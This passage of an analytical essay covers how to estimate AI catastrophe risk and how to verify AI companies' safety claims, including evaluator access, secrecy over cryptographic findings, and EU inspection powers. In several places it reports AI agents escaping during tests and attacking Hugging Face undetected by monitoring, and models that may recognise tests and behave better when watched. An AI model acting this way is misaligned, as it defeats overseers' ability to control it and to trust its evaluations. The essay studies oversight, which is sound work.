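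Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but that doesn't help a government decide on expensive measures that only make sense if the risk is high. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader is right, but Narayanan and Kapoor also make a separate argument about legitimacy, that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a risk estimate it can't explain to them.

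Small changes in risk are even harder to estimate than the risk itself. The mathematician Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That figure assumes a cut of 0.1 percentage points, such as from 3% to 2.9%. A relative cut of 0.1% would lower a 3% risk to 2.997% and save about 250,000 lives in expectation. Either cut would be well worth a few mathematicians' time, but nobody could measure it, so the case for the work depends on a plausible account of how it would help.

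Both sides can agree to score predictions about earlier events. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores such forecasts. Forecasts of smaller disasters would be more informative about collapse. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If such events turn out to be much rarer or much more common than people predicted, people should revise their estimates of larger ones, unless they expect a catastrophe to come without smaller disasters first.

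These predictions need precise wording. The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute didn't count this, because Anthropic had already released the models.

### Estimating each step separately

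People can also estimate the probability of each step in a scenario, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiply the results. This at least shows where the final number comes from. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021).

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level | 65% |
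| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still seem worth using | 40% |
| Some unsafe versions seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, although Carlsmith later raised the total to over 10%. The table shows how much new evidence should change the total. Someone who is now certain that people can build such AI can replace 65% with 100%, which raises the total only to about 8%. Evidence about whether people can regain control could matter much more. Replacing the 40% for permanent loss of power with 4% would cut the total to about 0.5%, but that step is also one of those we can learn least about from tests.

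Researchers can make such a model easier to check by deciding in advance how a test result would change it. Forecasters did something similar when they estimated pandemic risk for different results of a future laboratory trial.

### Pricing AI disasters as insurers price terrorism

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers had too few past cases to estimate their losses from terrorism. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) proposes adapting the US government's solution to this problem for AI.

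Each year the Treasury Department describes an imaginary attack in detail, and all but the smallest relevant insurers must calculate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Another organisation combines the answers, so the Treasury sees only anonymous totals. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. The government's whole terrorism insurance programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

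Insurers are used to estimating losses with their own money at stake, which gives them a reason to be realistic. Carpenter and colleagues expect this discipline to make implausible AI scenarios less influential. But the exercise they describe estimates only how much an attack would cost if it happened, not how likely it is.

*Dark Speculation*, which Carpenter also co-wrote, goes further and asks insurers to estimate both. It starts from a standard insurance formula:

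X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of disasters by time t, each Z is the loss from one disaster, and X(t) is the total loss. If a $240 billion disaster happened once every 50 years on average, the expected loss would be $4.8 billion a year, and the chance of at least one in the next decade would be about 18%. The 50-year figure is invented, and nobody has the records to estimate the real one for AI. The paper also stresses that people can't price a disaster nobody has imagined, so it calls for continuing to produce new scenarios.

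Financial markets could supply another estimate. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn extra interest but lose money if a specified disaster happens. If buyers who could lose everything demanded four extra percentage points of interest a year, they would probably put the annual chance of the disaster below 4%, because part of the extra interest is a reward for taking the risk. The estimate would be only as good as the buyers' information. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed a proper way to verify their customers' security.

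These methods work best for disasters that the economy would survive. Insurers and investors have no reason to price extinction correctly, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Trout (2024), who proposes charging AI developers for government disaster cover, accepts that even governments couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe. The Treasury's 2026 scenario assumes that cloud services return within a week, whereas a scenario about collapse would have to allow that they might never return.

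### When the argument itself may be wrong

Every one of these methods can contain a mistake, and for very small probabilities the chance of a mistake can matter more than the answer. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument about it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report concludes that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance. That figure is P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

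A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, or because somebody applied the theory badly or miscalculated.

The same formula applies to confident claims about AI, including confident predictions of doom. Apart from the first row, the figures below are invented.

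| Claim | Probability if the argument is sound | Chance that the argument is flawed | Probability if it is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report's rare catastrophe | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| "AI will almost certainly not cause a collapse" | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1% | About 0.1% |
| "AI will almost certainly kill everyone" | 99.99% | 1 in 10 | 10% | About 91% |

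For the prediction of doom, it helps to calculate the chance of survival:

P(not X) = P(not X | A) × P(A) + P(not X | not A) × P(not A)

Allowing for a mistake raises the chance of survival to 0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 9%, which is about 900 times what the original argument implied. Arguments about how superintelligent AI would behave have many steps and little experimental support, so a 10% chance of a serious flaw seems low. If the chance of a flaw were 50%, the probability of doom would fall to 55%.

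If an argument is flawed, we have to return to what we would have believed without it, which is P(X | not A), rather than accept the opposite conclusion. For AI, informed people disagree about that probability almost as much as about the final answer. The formula is therefore a good reason to distrust estimates like one in a million or 99.99%, but we can't use it to determine whether the right answer is nearer 1% or 20%.

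### Igniting the air and swallowing the Earth

Scientists have had to judge more than once whether an experiment could destroy the world. Before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, physicists worried that the heat might make nitrogen in the air fuse and start a reaction that would spread around the planet. Hans Bethe's calculations convinced colleagues that it would not. In *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller found that the air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could produce it, so the reaction would stop. They still recommended further work, because their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

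They were right about the air, but scientists at the same laboratory later badly underestimated the power of a bomb. Ord and colleagues describe the Castle Bravo test of 1954, which the designers expected to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

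Particle colliders raised similar fears. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York in 2000, some people worried it might create "strange matter" that would turn the whole Earth into strange matter too. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, but ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that published estimates went as high as 1 in 100,000.

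The calculation behind the lower figure had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk being estimated. The safety argument did have a gap. It relied on the Earth's survival, which is weaker evidence than it seems because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005. They corrected the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

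Physicists made a stronger case that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was safe. The main fear was that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They argued that any black hole would evaporate at once. Even if that was wrong, cosmic rays should already have made similar black holes, and the Earth has survived them. Those from the collider could be more dangerous only if black holes quickly lost their electric charge, and known physics suggests that black holes that don't evaporate wouldn't lose it quickly. And if a black hole could consume the Earth quickly, similar ones should have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. An error in one argument would not necessarily undermine the others. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody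 can be that sure of an argument, so we can learn almost nothing about the real risk from the figure beyond how confident Mangano was.

Physicists could use well-tested laws to calculate limits on what the air or a black hole might do. No settled theory limits how capable an AI system can become, what it will try to do or how people will respond. AI also has no natural record comparable to the billions of collisions caused by cosmic rays. And unlike nitrogen, AI systems keep changing, so an argument that is sound for one model may fail when its developer releases the next.

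AI developers can still use several independent arguments. Suppose a company argues that its model can't carry out an attack, that its safeguards would stop one, and that defenders could repair the damage. If each argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is one in 1,000. But if the evidence for both the model's limits and its safeguards depends on the model not recognising tests, one mistake could undermine both arguments. The chance that all three are flawed would then be closer to one in 100, as if the company had only two independent arguments.

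## Deciding whose findings to trust

The people who know most about a new AI model usually work for the company that makes it. They can read its records, run it without safeguards and test versions the public may never see. But their employer may gain or lose billions of dollars depending on what they report. If the company published everything, outsiders could check its findings, but attackers could also use some of them.

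### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

Critics accuse AI companies both of exaggerating danger and of hiding it. Critics made the first charge about Mythos Preview, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, which helps to sell it. Alarm might also lead to strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But companies also have a reason to hide danger, since admitting it may force them to delay a release. In Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worried that companies would probably break their own safety policies, at least in spirit, if AI became very risky within a few years.

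A company could exaggerate what its model can do while playing down how badly it controls the model. Claims that make a company look bad therefore deserve more trust than claims that make it look good. For example, according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), OpenAI's own report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what its agents were doing when they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent that failure, although it could have left out worse ones.

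Expensive actions are better evidence than warnings. A warning is weak evidence of danger if the company would probably have issued one about a harmless model too. Gioino reports that OpenAI disclosed another escape in September and paused training for the second time in three months. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous, and that OpenAI would pause training 50% of the time if the model were dangerous and 5% of the time if it were harmless. A pause then raises the probability of danger to about 53%. The 5% has to cover every reason for pausing when the model is harmless, including unfounded worry among managers.

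Companies are not the only ones with something to gain:

| Who | Why they might overstate the danger | Why they might understate it |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | To advertise a powerful model, or to get rules that hurt smaller rivals | To release models sooner and avoid fines and lawsuits |
| Their employees | To get attention, or to justify their own safety work | To protect their jobs and the value of their shares |
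| Outside evaluators | To attract funding and publish striking results | To keep the companies' permission to test models |
| Governments | To justify new powers | To avoid panic, protect an industry or keep a weakness for their own spies |
| Commentators | Campaigners need supporters and donations | Sceptics may have built their reputations on doubt |

METR, for example, says it raised funding commitments of around $71 million in six months. Raising money might be harder if it kept reporting that there was nothing to worry about. But it also needs companies to give it access, which could make it too lenient with them. A conflict of interest like this is a reason to check a finding, and it suggests which way any error is likely to go, but it doesn't show that the finding is wrong.

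### Six levels of checking

| Level | What outsiders can catch | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | Contradictions with what the company said before or does later | Almost everything else |
| Published method | Poor comparisons, too few attempts, conclusions that don't follow | Results that the company left out |
| Outside test through normal access | Safeguards that fail for ordinary users | Abilities that the safeguards hide, and models the company hasn't released |
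| Outside test with safeguards removed | Hidden abilities | How the company uses the model internally |
| Full investigation with internal records | What the agents did, what staff knew, and gaps in the company's account | Records that the company didn't keep or hand over |
| Independent replication | Lucky results and the first team's mistakes | Mistakes that both teams make, such as using tests that the model recognises |

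GAO tested chatbots through normal access, SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, and METR's investigators read OpenAI's internal records. More access usually helps, but an AI company that knows who is testing could give them a better-behaved version than the one it sells. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, which passed official tests because their software detected the test and cut emissions. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements from ordinary roads, where one car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. GAO avoided this problem by not telling the AI companies about its test.

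Testing the version of a model on sale can't show how the company uses its models internally. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that companies run models internally without key safeguards, and that their published tests may not represent this use. An investigator has to see a company's records to check these claims.

Checking what an evaluator did is more reliable than trusting its name. METR tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying that these tests were informal pilots and that nobody should consider the models "audited".

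Readers should also ask who decided what to publish. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed evidence that the companies had not made public. METR needed the companies' approval to publish any of that evidence. It might not have been given access without this arrangement, but if such a report doesn't mention a problem, readers can't tell whether the evaluator found nothing or a company held something back. An evaluator can reduce this uncertainty by stating how much the company removed and whether the removed material would change the conclusion.

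Independent replication is rare because outsiders need the company's model to do it. Even when AISI and Anthropic both replayed Mythos 5's attack on a software project, they disagreed about why newer models did better.

### Producing evidence before verifying it

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies mostly don't make claims that somebody could verify, although plans for outside checking often assume they do. Cotra helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR but was writing in a personal capacity. On loss of control, Cotra finds companies' claims too vague to verify or disprove, and says no company's claims cover all the important questions. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether they have simply trained their models to do well on those tests.

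Nobody can check the claim that "our agents are under control", but someone with the right records could check that "in the past three months, our agents broke a limit in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the runs in which they could have done so". Both claims are invented examples. A company would have to count the runs before it could make the second one.

Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence first, and to publish as much of it as they can. Investigators would work like scientists, coming up with hypotheses about the risk and finding ways to test them. Cotra expects three benefits:

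- Companies would learn from each other. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private, so they rely on each other's public documents, which are rarely detailed enough for another company to copy a safety method and see whether it works.
- Scientists outside the companies could take part. They would suffer from a loss of control like everyone else but gain much less than company staff from faster development, so they would probably be more willing to trade speed for safety.
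- Readers could judge the evaluators. If investigators have to show their evidence and methods, it is harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

A company could benefit greatly from being able to hire evaluators until one approves its model. Suppose each of five evaluators has a 20% chance of wrongly declaring a dangerous model safe. If their mistakes are independent, the company has a 67% chance of getting approval from at least one of them. Publishing the evidence would help outsiders spot the mistake, and so would requiring the company to disclose every evaluator it hired.

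Cotra accepts that investigators don't have time to publish everything, that companies will remove trade secrets, and that outsiders still have to trust investigators not to lie. The Hugging Face report described its methods but left out the investigators' code and AI prompts. The prompts matter because an AI model read most of the records, and different prompts might have revealed different behaviour. Alan Chan called the AI tools used in that review "super, super unreliable".

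A company that has to publish whatever it finds has a reason not to look. Governments could deal with this by requiring specific tests as well as publication.

Cotra's argument is strongest for claims about loss of control, because a record of AI agents breaking rules seldom helps an attacker. It is much weaker when the evidence is itself a method of attack.

### The case for secrecy

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks by quantum computers. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government but withheld their methods and the exact dates of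 the discoveries. They also did not name any algorithm, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out.

The methods are kept secret because an attacker can use a published one at once, while defenders may need years to replace their cryptography. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the weaknesses and are hurrying, don't expect to finish replacing it in their own systems until the first half of 2027.

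But secrecy also stops outsiders from judging how serious the weaknesses are. On 2 December three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat". The Rupture Brief says Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

Both could be true, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them later. A rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca shows when this matters. Let x be the number of years that messages must stay secret, y the years it will take to switch to safe encryption, and z the years until somebody can break the old kind. Some secrets will leak if

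x + y > z

Suppose messages must stay secret for ten years (x), switching to new encryption takes two years (y), and the old encryption lasts another five (z). A message sent just before the switch is complete should stay secret until year 12, but spies could read it from year 5. Outsiders can estimate x and y, but they can't estimate z without knowing what the companies found.

*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work.

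The companies' joint statement doesn't mention a pause. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, Reuters reported a day later that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. Either way, someone who read only the joint statement would not have known about the request.

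The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust today's cryptography largely because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it. Nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

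Whether a pause helps depends on how an adversary would get the results. A pause leaves less to steal, but it gives defenders less warning of anything the adversary would discover independently. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is some evidence for Goldwasser's view, though a laboratory with weaker models might take much longer.

The people giving advice here also have interests. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it may want to keep some weaknesses secret in order to exploit them. It reportedly exploited one flaw in Windows for more than five years before warning Microsoft. In 2017 hackers published the agency's tool for doing so, and NotPetya's creators used it to help their malware spread. Keeping a weakness secret is therefore safest when somebody is also fixing it.

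### Checking a result without publishing it

A company can sometimes prove that an attack works without revealing how. Suppose it claims to have broken RSA, a widely used form of encryption that relies on the difficulty of working out which two prime numbers were multiplied to get a very large number. A sceptic could choose two secret primes and send the company only their product. If the company replied with the primes, it would have shown that it could break keys of that length. If it could break only short keys, repeating the test at several lengths would let outsiders estimate the cost of breaking the longer keys that people use. But a public test would tell adversaries which type of encryption to attack, so the company might have to take the test in private.

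Private tests need reviewers whom both sides trust. Governments can use people with security clearances. Faisal reports that the NSA is considering requiring clearances for sensitive code-breaking work in the AI industry, and requiring that the agency see any significant findings first. But cleared reviewers can't show the public their reasons. Their verdict would be more convincing if the company's critics helped choose them, and if they published their question and the standard for answering it in advance.

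Each extra reviewer gives attackers another target. METR disclosed that attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

Researchers can be much more open about tests that use harmless stand-ins. Active Site could publish detailed results because its volunteers worked with a virus that can't replicate by itself. If the dangerous version of a task differs in some important way, cleared reviewers can check that difference, and anyone can check the rest.

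Companies can also publish their evidence after somebody has fixed the weakness. Until then, they can publish a hash of it, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, so that they can't change the evidence without anyone noticing. Anthropic and OpenAI could do the same with the dates of their cryptography discoveries. Delayed publication works well for software, which people can often fix within months, and less well for cryptography. It may never work for instructions for making a pathogen, because nobody can patch the human body the way they patch software. In biology, outsiders will have to rely mostly on stand-ins and trusted reviewers.

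### What official inspectors can see

The European Union has had the power to inspect general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. *Article 92* of the law allows the European Commission's AI Office to test a model either to check whether a company is following the rules, when the company's information is not enough to show this, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets inspectors ask for a model's weights, its source code and the same access that the company's own employees have. Inspectors can also make the company switch off logs of their activity, which makes it harder for the company to learn the test questions and train its next model on them. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous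 12 months. This protects against evaluators who favor AI companies, but it could count against some of the most experienced evaluators.

These powers would let the EU go as far as a full investigation using internal records. But the experts have to keep companies' secrets, so the public may get a conclusion without the evidence behind it.

The first attempt to use the powers has begun slowly. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's break-ins after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that the Commission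 was assessing the companies' replies.

The law may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and the agents broke out during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt it. If the lawyers are right, inspectors will have the least power over unreleased models, including prototypes like the one most involved in the Hugging Face attack.

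In the United States, the government does much of its checking of AI models in secret. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the government has rejected or pulled back several of them. It is unclear why officials keep this secret, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from telling what the reviewers found or whether their decisions were sensible. Publicly available models may also make AI look safer than it is, since the ones that worried the reviewers most aren't among them.

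### The dismissals at OpenAI

Investigators with full access to records still need employees to tell them which records matter. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that was partly about contact with outside evaluators.

On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed the three researchers for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the decision was related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details. The Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) also gives the researchers' account. Korbak reported being dismissed, according to the explanation given, over communications with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack.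 Korbak replied that "talking to METR" was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve people's ability to monitor AI, and the researchers' letter says Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To find out what happened, an independent person would need to read the messages and the policy, and check how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rule. The public has seen none of this, so outsiders have little basis for choosing between the accounts.

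The dismissals could weaken later investigations whichever account is right. The researchers warned in their letter that former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly. If ten employees know about a serious problem and each independently has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an investigator, the investigator has a 97% chance of hearing about it. If fear cuts each employee's chance to 5%, the investigator's chance falls to 40%. Companies and evaluators could reduce this danger by agreeing in writing, before an investigation starts, what employees may share and how the company will protect those who share it.
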